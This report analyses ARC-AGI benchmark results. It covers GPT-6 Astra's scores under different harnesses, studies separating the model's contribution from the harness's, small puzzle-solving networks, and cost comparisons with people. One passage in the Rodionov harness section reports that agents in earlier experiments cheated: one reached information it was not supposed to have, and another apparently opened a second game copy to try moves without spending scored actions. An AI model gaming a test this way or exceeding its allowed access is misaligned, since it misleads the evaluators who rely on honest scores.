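When the interviewer asked whether AGI would require a model that keeps learning after training or whether writing things down would be enough, Brockman said that whether memory sits in the weights or in notes is a detail, as is whether the system is a transformer or something else. He said that two years earlier people would have thought models needed to take in extremely long texts, but that shorter texts plus a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far". He also said that progress looks exponential from a distance but consists of "paradigm shifts" up close, which is similar to the view that scale and ideas depend on each other.

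The scores fit more than one explanation. Anthropic's Opus models went from 0.18% to 1.5% to 30.2% between May and July, and each interpreted the games better than the one before, which looks like one process continuing. Google and Anthropic also came close to Astra's best score within about ten weeks, so if Astra depended on a secret idea, they would have had to find or copy it very quickly. That is possible, because AI companies watch each other closely and researchers move between them, so ideas can spread in months. The companies may also have been working on the same idea before September.

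Longer reasoning between moves explains little of Astra's best result. In the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9% at its best setting and 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". Most of what it needed must therefore have come from its training and from the memory the Provider Adapter gave it. The scores don't show whether the training was larger, different or both.

### Whether the models had practised on similar games

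Astra may have practised on large numbers of generated games, as ARC Prize suspects earlier models did with grid puzzles. ARC Prize warned of this at launch, and wants its official results to cover only systems not specially prepared for the test.

Games are well suited to this kind of practice because a game automatically shows when a player has finished a level. ARC Prize built its game engine to run at at least 1,000 frames a second, or about 86 million a day, and the software is public. A developer could use AI coding tools to write new games for the engine, then let a model play them. ARC Prize has also released 342 recordings of people playing the public games, which a developer could use as examples.

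Training on the hidden games would help even more. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that AI companies could train on the hidden games if they leaked. Nothing published so far suggests that any company has broken its agreement to keep no data from ARC Prize's tests.

There is also no public evidence that Astra was trained on similar games. ARC Prize's report on the model contains nothing like the colour code that revealed that Gemini was familiar with the grid puzzles. But such a clue would be harder to find here, because the games have no numbers or labels with a standard meaning that a model could repeat. OpenAI states in a footnote that the changes to its test setup "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but the footnote covers the software around the model and doesn't mention the training data.

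Astra's low number of actions can't settle the question either. A person who sees a game for the first time uses many moves to find out how it works. Someone who had played hundreds of similar games would need fewer, because they could better guess what the keys do and what the goal might be. Astra could have beaten the baseline through experience with similar games, or by learning more from each observation.

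If practice did help, it must have taught more than familiarity with games. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were already familiar with many video games, which often led them to wrong conclusions. Practice on thousands of varied games might teach a model a general procedure, such as testing each key, writing down the result and revising its theory of the game when a prediction fails.

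## Whether the model or the software around it earns the score

A programmer can also build such a procedure into the harness, the software around the model. For example, if a model rarely tests its own theories, the harness can run a test after every move. If high scores depend on such help, the new idea came from the engineers who wrote the harness rather than from the model's training, but the model deserves the credit if the harness only lets it use abilities it already has.

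The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, raises this question directly.

### What the two official setups keep between turns

OpenAI examined what information was available to GPT-5.6 Sol when ARC Prize tested it in the Standard harness in July 2026. The harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action, keeping its past moves and brief notes but not the plans and deductions behind them. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest messages.

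A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record holds at most 42 screens, even at one character per cell. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) gives human baselines that total 17,135 actions for the 183 levels of the public games, or about 94 per level. A model that matched the human baseline on a level of that length would therefore no longer have its first moves in the record by the time it finished.

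For Astra, the Provider Adapter preserves the hidden reasoning. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, models can't run code or search the web unless ARC Prize explicitly states otherwise.

When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it changed the Standard harness, rewording the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so their very low scores come from a slightly less helpful prompt.

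ARC Prize ran Astra on the hidden games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness but made little difference in the Provider Adapter. The gain probably arose because the model loses its reasoning after each move in the Standard harness and has to work out much of the game again. Token counts support this explanation, since Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter in the 167 cases where it solved a game at the same effort level in both setups.

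Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with hidden reasoning turned off than with a little of it. This may be because the model then did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

The gap had narrowed by November. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the Provider Adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the Standard harness (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.7% for the model, presumably from the Provider Adapter. Anthropic's model therefore leads OpenAI's in the Standard harness but apparently trails it in the Provider Adapter.

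### An assembled system or an ordinary memory

TNW concluded that "an assembled system" scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. It noted that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which is another reason to favour the lower score. Deciding what to write down is part of learning a new task, and Astra often seems to have failed because it did this badly.

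OpenAI responds that its models lack memory under the Standard harness that they normally have. It trains them to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and its products preserve that reasoning. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI ran the test itself and had an interest in the result, but any developer can use the same settings.

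Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that all of a developer's customers can use and that weren't created for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and costs.

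The Provider Adapter is legitimate under Chollet's rule because it contains no information about the games, so Astra must have worked out any game rules it preserves. It also gives Astra conditions closer to those of the human testers, who remembered their reasoning from one key press to the next. A person who forgot it after each press and could keep only short notes would surely score lower too.

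Memory alone cannot explain Astra's result either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%. Without them, Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games and Sol scored 7.8%. The better model therefore seems to have contributed more than the change of harness. Their contributions cannot be separated exactly, partly because OpenAI tested Sol with memory on public games and ARC Prize tested Astra with memory on hidden ones.

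### A harness written by hand

Other harnesses add much more than memory. At launch, ARC Prize reported results for a hand-written harness that came out of testing with Duke University. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, the model scored 0% either way.

The Decoder reads this as evidence that custom strategies don't transfer to unfamiliar games. The 97.1% also shows that Opus could read the screen and send valid moves, so its failures elsewhere had some other cause. ARC Prize uses the result to justify keeping such harnesses off its official leaderboard, because it wants to measure the model's intelligence. A score achieved with a harness designed for particular games also reflects the intelligence of the people who designed it.

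But two games are a small sample, and some games are much harder than others. In Rodionov's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on one public game and 0.07% on another with the same general-purpose harness, which contained no rules or solutions for either. So a harness can succeed on one game and fail on another even if nobody tailored it to the first.

### Four designs for the same agent

Rodionov, a researcher at the AI company SingularityNET, ran the most careful published comparison of harnesses. Rodionov had earlier built an agent that combined several techniques and played well, but nobody could tell which techniques mattered. In the new study, Rodionov added them one at a time.

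All four designs used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which can save files and run Python. A simple control program sent it instructions and restarted failed levels, but made no decisions about how to play. The designs differed in what Codex had to do with its theory of a game:

- Textual. Codex kept a written description of how the game worked. It could write short scripts when it wanted to, but didn't have to maintain any.
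- Executable. Codex also maintained a program that simulated the game, and used it to plan.
- Simplification. The control program also kept asking Codex to simplify its simulator, for instance by replacing special cases with a shared rule.
- Verification. Codex also received templates and checking programs. These replayed every recorded move in the simulator and compared the predicted screens with the real ones, cell by cell.

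Suppose a key moves a block two cells to the right unless a wall is in the way. A textual agent might write this rule down and later overlook the exception. In the verification design, a simulator without the exception would predict the wrong screen the first time a wall blocked the move, and the checking program would report the error.

Rodionov tested each design with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Each combination played all 25 public games once, for a total of 400 playthroughs.

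| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% | 72.5% |

A better model and more reasoning raised the average by 38 points. Within each row, the best and worst designs were only 5 to 14 points apart. Every design improved each time Rodionov switched to the better model or raised the reasoning effort.

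The techniques had mixed effects. Requiring a simulator helped in one setting, made almost no difference in another and lowered the score in both GPT-5.5 settings, perhaps because maintaining the simulator took effort away from playing. Simplification helped in three settings but lowered the score in the weakest one, where Codex may have been reorganising a theory that was still wrong. Verification scored highest in every setting but used about two to three times as many tokens as the textual design.

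Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In one playthrough, the verification design with GPT-5.5 got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.8% on a game where two other designs scored over 90%. One failure of that size lowers a 25-game average by almost four points, which is more than the gap between the textual and verification designs in the last row.

Rodionov then gave updated versions of these two designs to GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the textual design scored 92.3% and left five levels unsolved, while verification scored 99.0% and solved every level. At maximum effort, both finished all 183 levels, with scores of 96.0% and 98.8%. The textual design used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong enough model therefore didn't need Rodionov's extra techniques to finish the public games efficiently.

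The study compares good harnesses with one another. Even the simplest of the four designs gave the model saved files, Python and a continuing conversation, so the results don't show that harnesses matter little. Sol scored 96.0% with the textual design but 13.3% on the same games in the minimal official setup.

All the games were also public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out, so the models' training data may have included material about them. Rodionov hid the games' names, removed all mention of ARC and blocked web access, but a model could still recognise a game by its appearance. The precautions were necessary because every tool a harness adds may give an agent another way to cheat. In earlier experiments, one agent gained access to information it wasn't supposed to have, and another apparently opened a second copy of a game in which it could try moves without using up scored actions.

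### Schema and its rivals

Schema, from a team at Impossible Research and two American universities, makes the model follow something like the scientific method. As described by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, it has four steps:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and an action.
2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports any wrong predictions. The model revises the program until it fits.
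3. The model chooses a goal, and the harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches it. This search uses no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. As soon as the real screen differs from the prediction, it stops and returns the surprise to the model.

In one public game, for example, the program predicts that a key will stay orange after a move, but the key turns blue. The harness then cancels the remaining moves, and the model has to work out what changed the colour.

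Zeng and colleagues used the public games to compare Schema with the official minimal harness and with the models' usual programming tools, Claude Code and Codex. The models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the minimal harness.

| Model | Usual programming tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
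| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

The researchers conclude that leading models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments and need the right harness to use it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the models lack some basic capacity for learning new tasks. But the harness prescribes a way of learning that people devised and that the models apparently didn't follow consistently by themselves.

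To see which steps mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines. The full system scored 72.9%. Without the check against past moves it scored 62.3%, without the search 59.2%, and without the check during play 52.4%. In that last version, the model often continued with a plan after its prediction had failed. In one level, it wrongly assumed it could refuel repeatedly at the same station, took 42 more actions after the first sign of trouble and ran out of energy.

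Replacing the program with a prose description cut the score to 58.8%, which seems to contradict Rodionov's finding that a simulator often didn't help. The experiments differ in several ways, including the model and the difficulty of the games. Prose also can't be run, so the change probably disabled Schema's other steps too, whereas Rodionov's textual agent had instructions written for working from notes.

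Because several teams used GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the same 25 games, their results can be set side by side.

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Official minimal harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, as Zeng and colleagues ran it | 62.3% |
| Rodionov's textual design | 96.0% |
| Schema | 96.7% |
| Rodionov's verification design | 98.8% |

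Scores with the same model weights range from 13% to 99%. The most surprising gap is between the third and fourth rows, since both systems are Codex with saved notes and Python. Rodionov's version also told Codex to keep a description of the game's rules, explain each failed attempt and look for missed clues when it had been stuck on a level for a long time. Those instructions may have raised the score more than the simulator and checking programs that came later. Different action limits and versions of Codex could also account for some of the gap.

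Scores published by such teams need careful reading. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported that Schema's first release scored 99% with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together. The team ran every game with Opus first, used Fable to rerun those that scored below 80%, and kept the better result for each. ARC Prize had not verified that score. The newer figures are separate for each model.

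PRO-LONG, a harness by Alexis Fox and colleagues, imposes less structure. It stores a game's history in an external log, and the model retrieves only the parts it needs. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that PRO-LONG scored about the same as Schema and another specialised harness while using between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens. Strands Agents' own harness, which builds on PRO-LONG, reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. According to TNW, a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia also let Opus 5 clear every level. Outside developers can normally use only the public games, so neither result is directly comparable with the 30.2% that Opus 5 scored on hidden games in the official harness.

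If a searchable log is enough for a strong model, much of what elaborate harnesses supply may be memory and the ability to run code. A scientific procedure seems to matter more for models that don't yet follow one on their own. Results on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, are consistent with this. Schema raised the number of games that GPT-6 Astra won from 11 to 19 out of 21 at medium reasoning effort, but only from 19 to 21 at maximum effort. The gain at maximum effort couldn't have been larger, though, because there were only 21 games.

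### Whether harness ideas move into models

ARC Prize argues that good ideas from harnesses are eventually built into models, and gives chain-of-thought reasoning as its example. People first got models to reason step by step by asking them to or by including worked examples in the prompt. Developers later trained reasoning models to do it unasked. If the same happens with today's harnesses, the distinction between model and harness is temporary.

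ARC-AGI-2 may be a second example. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself and 54% with a harness from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly had the model propose an answer, check it and improve it. Six months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on the same test, which ARC Prize gives to models without any agent harness or tools. Later models therefore no longer needed Poetiq's loop to reach 54%. They may have learned to propose and check answers within their own reasoning, or they may have practised on many similar puzzles.

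Astra's behaviour is more direct evidence. ARC Prize also ran it in PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it saw, the kind of check that Schema's designers had built into their harness. Even in the Standard harness, Astra kept its notes in a precise symbolic shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this a vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models.

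OpenAI hasn't said how Astra acquired these habits. It may have trained the model on records of agents working in similar harnesses, in which case people had the idea and training passed it on to the model. Or reinforcement learning may have reinforced the habits because they led to more wins. The two explanations are hard to separate. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, had no human reasoning to copy, but its developers rewarded it for writing out its own.

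Chain-of-thought reasoning is also a favourable example, because ARC Prize chose it after the technique had already moved into models. Test-time training won ARC contests two years running, yet there is no public evidence that leading commercial models adjust their weights for each puzzle. Some tools can't usefully move into a model, though the skill of using them well seems to. A model can learn when to run a program, but ordinary software will still run it more exactly and with less computation than a neural network imitating it.

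Scores in the Standard harness are the best measure of this movement because that harness has barely changed since June. The record rose from 1.5% with Opus 4.8 to 79% with Fable 5.2, so models have become far better at choosing what to remember and test on their own. The remaining gap of about 19 points for Fable 5.2 and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that part of their performance still depends on their developers' memory features.

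### Testing models and harnesses in every combination

ARC Prize could measure how much the model and the harness each contribute by running several generations of models in several harnesses on the same new, hidden games. One harness would provide only short notes, a second would retain all reasoning, a third would add code, and a fourth would add Schema's checks. The teams would have to finish their harnesses before anyone designed the games. Each combination would need several runs, because one stuck playthrough can change an average by four points.

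Suppose an old model scored 10% with short notes and 90% with Schema's checks. If a new model scored 90% with retained reasoning alone, it would be able to do for itself whatever the checks had done for the old one. If it still needed the checks to reach 90%, the engineers' work would still be essential. If both models scored poorly in every harness, the high scores on public games would probably be due largely to familiarity with those games.

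In a further condition, each model would write its own harness using only the public games, then play the hidden games with it. A model that did as well with its own harness as with one built by experts would no longer need people to supply the ideas behind the harness.

The test should also include people. ARC Prize's human testers had their normal memory but no code or scratch pad, so they had more than the Standard harness gives a model and less than PRO-LONG gives it. Some testers could play under the Standard harness's restrictions, for instance by passing a few written notes to a new player after every move. If their scores fell as far as Astra's did, the Standard harness would mainly be measuring how much forgetting lowers scores.

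## How much data, computation and money a solution takes

Once several models had scored above 90% on the grid tasks, their accuracy hardly differed, and the debate moved to how much data, computation and money a solution takes. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues repeated ARC Prize's view that efficiency, unlike accuracy, still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". If they were right, a solution that uses few resources is better evidence of a new idea than one that uses many, which mostly shows what scaling can do.

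People in this debate use "efficiency" to mean different things, and a system can use little data but a lot of electricity, or the reverse. Chollet's formula for intelligence includes prior knowledge and experience but not computation or money. Yet ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

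### Small networks that train on the test puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by the researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025. It has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek's R1. It solves a puzzle by repeatedly revising a guess:

1. The network receives the input grid, a first guess at the output grid and a block of numbers that serves as scratch memory.
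2. It updates the scratch memory several times, each time using the input, the current guess and the memory itself.
3. It uses the memory to revise the guess.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times.

The same small network performs all these steps, so repeated passes replace extra layers. During training, the program compares the network's guess with the correct answer after every round, which teaches it to improve a poor guess.

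TRM is not pretrained on text. It learns a puzzle's rule by training on that puzzle's worked examples, along with altered copies and other puzzles. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. R1 had scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize listed it at 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2025, when the best commercial model in the same comparison scored 8.6%.

TRM developed from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. HRM links a slow network, meant for planning, to a fast one, meant for details, a design based on ideas about the brain. In August 2025 ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which found that the hierarchy made little difference. An ordinary transformer of similar size came within about five percentage points of HRM's score. Feeding each answer back for revision mattered more, and a single round added about 13 points.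 HRM also kept most of its score when it trained only on the worked examples of the test puzzles.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the independent researcher Vakde trained a small, fairly standard transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card. The model matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. All three systems train on the worked examples of the test puzzles, which probably explains more of their success than the special designs do.

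### Finding a rule by compression

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses even less data. It has 76,000 parameters and sees one puzzle at a time:

1. The program gives the network random weights.
2. It trains the network to reproduce the puzzle's known grids from a short code. The missing output grid has no correct answer to train on.
3. Training penalises both the length of the code and the information needed to correct the network's mistakes.
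4. After about 20 minutes, the program takes whatever the network produces for the missing grid as the answer.

Compression can reveal a rule because a rule is shorter than a list of its results. A cell with ten possible colours takes about 3.3 bits to record, so three output grids of ten by ten cells take about 1,000 bits. If each output is a mirror image of its input, and that rule takes 50 bits to describe, anyone who has the inputs can replace the 1,000 bits with 50. A wrong rule would need a list of corrections, which would make the description longer. The shortest description therefore tends to contain the right rule, which also gives the missing output grid.

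CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built some knowledge into the network's structure, which treats colours as interchangeable and handles a rotated grid the same way as the original.

CompressARC uses little data but a lot of energy. The graphics card it ran on is rated at 200 watts, so 20 minutes on a puzzle can use about 240,000 joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and needs about 30 seconds for such a puzzle, or 600 joules. CompressARC can use about 400 times as much energy per puzzle as a person, and it fails on four out of five puzzles.

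### Whether a clever design can replace scale

These systems weaken the claim that ARC requires a huge pretrained model. They also support Chollet's view that a system can learn a rule from very few examples if it can change itself while working on the task.

But the comparison with R1 overstates TRM's advantage. R1 received the worked examples in a prompt and answered with fixed weights, while TRM trained on them. R1 can also write software and answer questions about history, whereas TRM produces only grids. The method also works on Sudoku and mazes, but Jolicoeur-Martineau had to train a separate version for each kind of puzzle.

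The small networks also lost most of their score when the rules became more complex. TRM fell from 45% on ARC-AGI-1 to 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Larger systems had a similar drop when ARC-AGI-2 came out, but recovered within about a year. Small networks have also improved. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest. That is more than four times TRM's 8%, but the network is about eleven times as large, so scores rose as networks grew here too.

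A system without any neural network is cheaper still. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, which uses hand-written detectors for core knowledge to guide its search for short programs that explain a puzzle. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks at $0.000035 per task, or about 29,000 tasks per dollar. A second version, which people had to adapt to the new problem, rediscovers equations that describe how real quantities change over time, so the principle isn't limited to coloured grids.

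Case and Danger don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. They got their best ARC result, 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, by combining AlexNot with the neural network that won in 2025. Ideas from small systems seem to have been most useful as parts of larger systems. The 2025 winning entry, for example, used components from TRM.

### Contests with limited computation

ARC Prize's contests test efficiency directly, because entries run offline on limited hardware. An earlier version of ARC Prize's leaderboard page lists a computing limit of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

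NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, competing as NVARC, won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at 20 cents per task. NVIDIA says the team adapted a model with 4 billion parameters. NVARC built on the ARChitects' test-time training system from the year before and added a large collection of generated puzzles. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. At about the same time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. That is about 14 points more than NVARC, at eleven times the cost per task.

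ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set the 2026 target at 85% within the contest's limits, and four teams passed it. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, less than five points below the best commercial score. If the limit of 42 cents still applied, the winner solved these tasks for a tiny fraction of what the first systems above 50% had cost.

The ARC-AGI-3 games were harder, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. But Tufa Labs' winning system, which was built for the games, scored 72.56%, higher than the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra scored in the Standard harness at a cost of $26,098.

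The efficiency gap on the grid tasks closed within a year of Chollet and colleagues' judgement, at least when measured in money. It's less clear that a new idea closed it. Entrants may start from pretrained models that companies have released, and these improved a great deal during the year. The limits cover the cost of answering but not the cost of making these models.

Tufa Labs credits such models for much of its progress. When it led the games contest in June, its system ran Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters, and let the model write and run its own Python code. The team told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images as well as text. Hand-made tools lowered the score. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, even though the contest exists to encourage new ideas. But contest teams added the training and search that made small models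 competitive, and their rivals could download the same base models.

### What an answer costs

The price of commercial answers has fallen even faster than contest scores have risen. OpenAI never set a price for the o3 preview, but its cost can be estimated from its token counts. The model produced about 335,000 tokens per task in the cheaper setting and about 57 million in the more expensive one. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI then charged for o1's output, each task would have cost about $20 in the cheaper setting and $3,400 in the other.

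| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 answers | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | About $20 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 answers | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | About $3,400 |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | ARC-AGI-1 | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-1 | 89.0% | $0.02 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |
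| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

The figures for 2026 come from ARC Prize's posts on Opus 4.8 and its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of scoring near 88% fell more than 100,000-fold in 19 months. That exaggerates the progress, because most of the o3 preview's cost came from answering each task 1,024 times. DeepSeek's model scored 13 points higher than the o3 preview's cheaper setting, at a thousandth of the price. On ARC-AGI-2, the cost of scoring between 54% and 62% fell almost 800-fold in about eight months.

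Solving these puzzles now costs much more with a person than with a machine. ARC Prize's testers cost at least $4.40 per attempt at an ARC-AGI-2 task, before bonuses, and they solved about the same share of the test grids as DeepSeek's model did for four cents.

Prices can fall without any advance in how a model learns. Chips improve, companies accept lower profits to win customers, and developers train small models on the output of large ones. Training on similar puzzles may also let a model reach the answer with less reasoning. Developers who match an earlier score also avoid the cost of discovering how to reach it.

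The cost of reaching a given score has also fallen outside ARC. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a broad set of tests at about 15% of the cost per task, two months after Astra came out. Most of the saving comes from Sol's listed token prices, which are a fifth of Astra's. The rest suggests that Sol also needed fewer tokens.

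### Astra and people on the same games

Using the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $18,817. ARC Prize compares Astra's costs with two estimates for people, one based on what it paid them and the other on what the energy their brains used would cost as electricity.

| | Calculation | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, Provider Adapter, high effort | $18,817 ÷ 55 | $342 |
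| Astra, Standard harness, maximum effort | $26,098 ÷ 55 | $475 |
| Person, fee for the session | $115 ÷ 9 | $12.78 |
| Person, brain energy | $0.006 ÷ 9 | $0.00067 |

Astra costs about 27 times as much as a person by the first estimate. But ARC Prize's figure of $12.78 is per attempt, and people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games. If the hidden games are about as hard for people, each game a person completes costs roughly $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus, so Astra costs about ten times as much.

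The fee is also a poor measure of what human work costs. It comes to $77 an hour because ARC Prize had to persuade strangers to visit a test centre. At $20 an hour, a ten-minute game would cost about $3.30, and Astra would cost about 100 times as much as a human attempt. Astra's bill includes whatever OpenAI charges towards its chips, staff, training costs and profit.

The ratio of about 500,000 compares Astra's commercial price with the cost of only the electricity needed to match a brain's energy use. A like-for-like comparison would require knowing how much electricity Astra's chips used, which OpenAI hasn't published. If electricity made up only 1% of the bill, Astra would still have used about 5,000 times as much energy as a brain. The human figure leaves out the rest of the body and the higher cost of food compared with electricity.

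More reasoning made Astra cheaper to run. With the Provider Adapter, the whole test cost $23,457 with reasoning turned off and $17,332 at maximum effort. In the Standard harness, the cost fell from $49,791 to $26,098. A model that works out a game early probably needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request to the model. All twelve runs still cost more than $10,000, the cap ARC Prize normally sets for a test.

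Astra's clearest advantage over people is that it used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. ARC Prize treats the number of actions as a measure of how much experience a player needs in an unfamiliar environment. This measure is close to the experience in Chollet's formula, but it leaves out everything a player learned before the first move of the game.

A person does that earlier learning over a life of seeing and handling things, while Astra did it in a training run of undisclosed size. The gap between them depends on what counts as data. People learn language from far less text than models do, but if LeCun's estimate of how much a child sees is right, nobody has shown that people learn from less data overall.

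### Evolution and childhood as training

People who expect scaling to succeed reply that humans learn less efficiently than they appear to, because a test-taker who learns a rule from three examples has had a childhood of practice and a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. ARC's design relies on this background, since it assumes that test-takers have core knowledge. Amodei makes the same point when he compares pretraining to something between evolution and personal learning.

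A human brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, which would cost about $700 at the electricity price ARC Prize uses. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, they use that much energy in roughly two minutes. But millions of people can use the model once it is trained, while each person has to grow up and learn separately. An expensive training run may therefore cost less per user than educating one more specialist, if millions of users need the work done.

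Evolution is harder to fit into the comparison. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, at up to two bits each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The weights of a leading language model take up hundreds of times as much space. Evolution may have taken an immense amount of trial and error to produce the genome, but the genome is too small to hold anything like an internet's worth of facts. Chollet's formula counts the useful information a learner starts with but leaves out the trial and error needed to find it, so evolution's long search does not by itself lower people's efficiency under the formula.

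Anyone who counts the search has to apply the same rule to machines. Models learn from text written by people who also had childhoods and ancestors, so those people's experience would count as part of the model's training too. Such a total has no natural stopping point, and it can't show which learner is more efficient.

The difference matters most where data is scarce. A developer can collect or generate millions of examples of programming problems, so it hardly matters commercially that a person would need fewer. But a developer can't get millions of examples of one new client's habits, the case Sutton raised. The model has to learn them from a few conversations, as a new employee does, and its low price per answer doesn't help if it needs more examples than the client will provide.

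## Whether ARC-AGI results hold outside the benchmark

Learning one client's habits is very different from playing the games in ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that success at one predicts success at the other. It describes the test as having "a tightly bounded scope and format". Each game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A client, however, may give contradictory instructions or never say whether the work was good enough.

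When ARC Prize launched the games, it warned that a full score would not prove AGI. It repeated the warning in September 2026, although it considered GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. It is now working out how to test open-ended invention and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### The same two models on other tests

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra about two months apart, and several groups tested both. The two models tied on a general index of ability in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The figures for computer use come from OpenAI.

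| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Artificial Analysis' general index, at Astra's launch | 61 | 61 |
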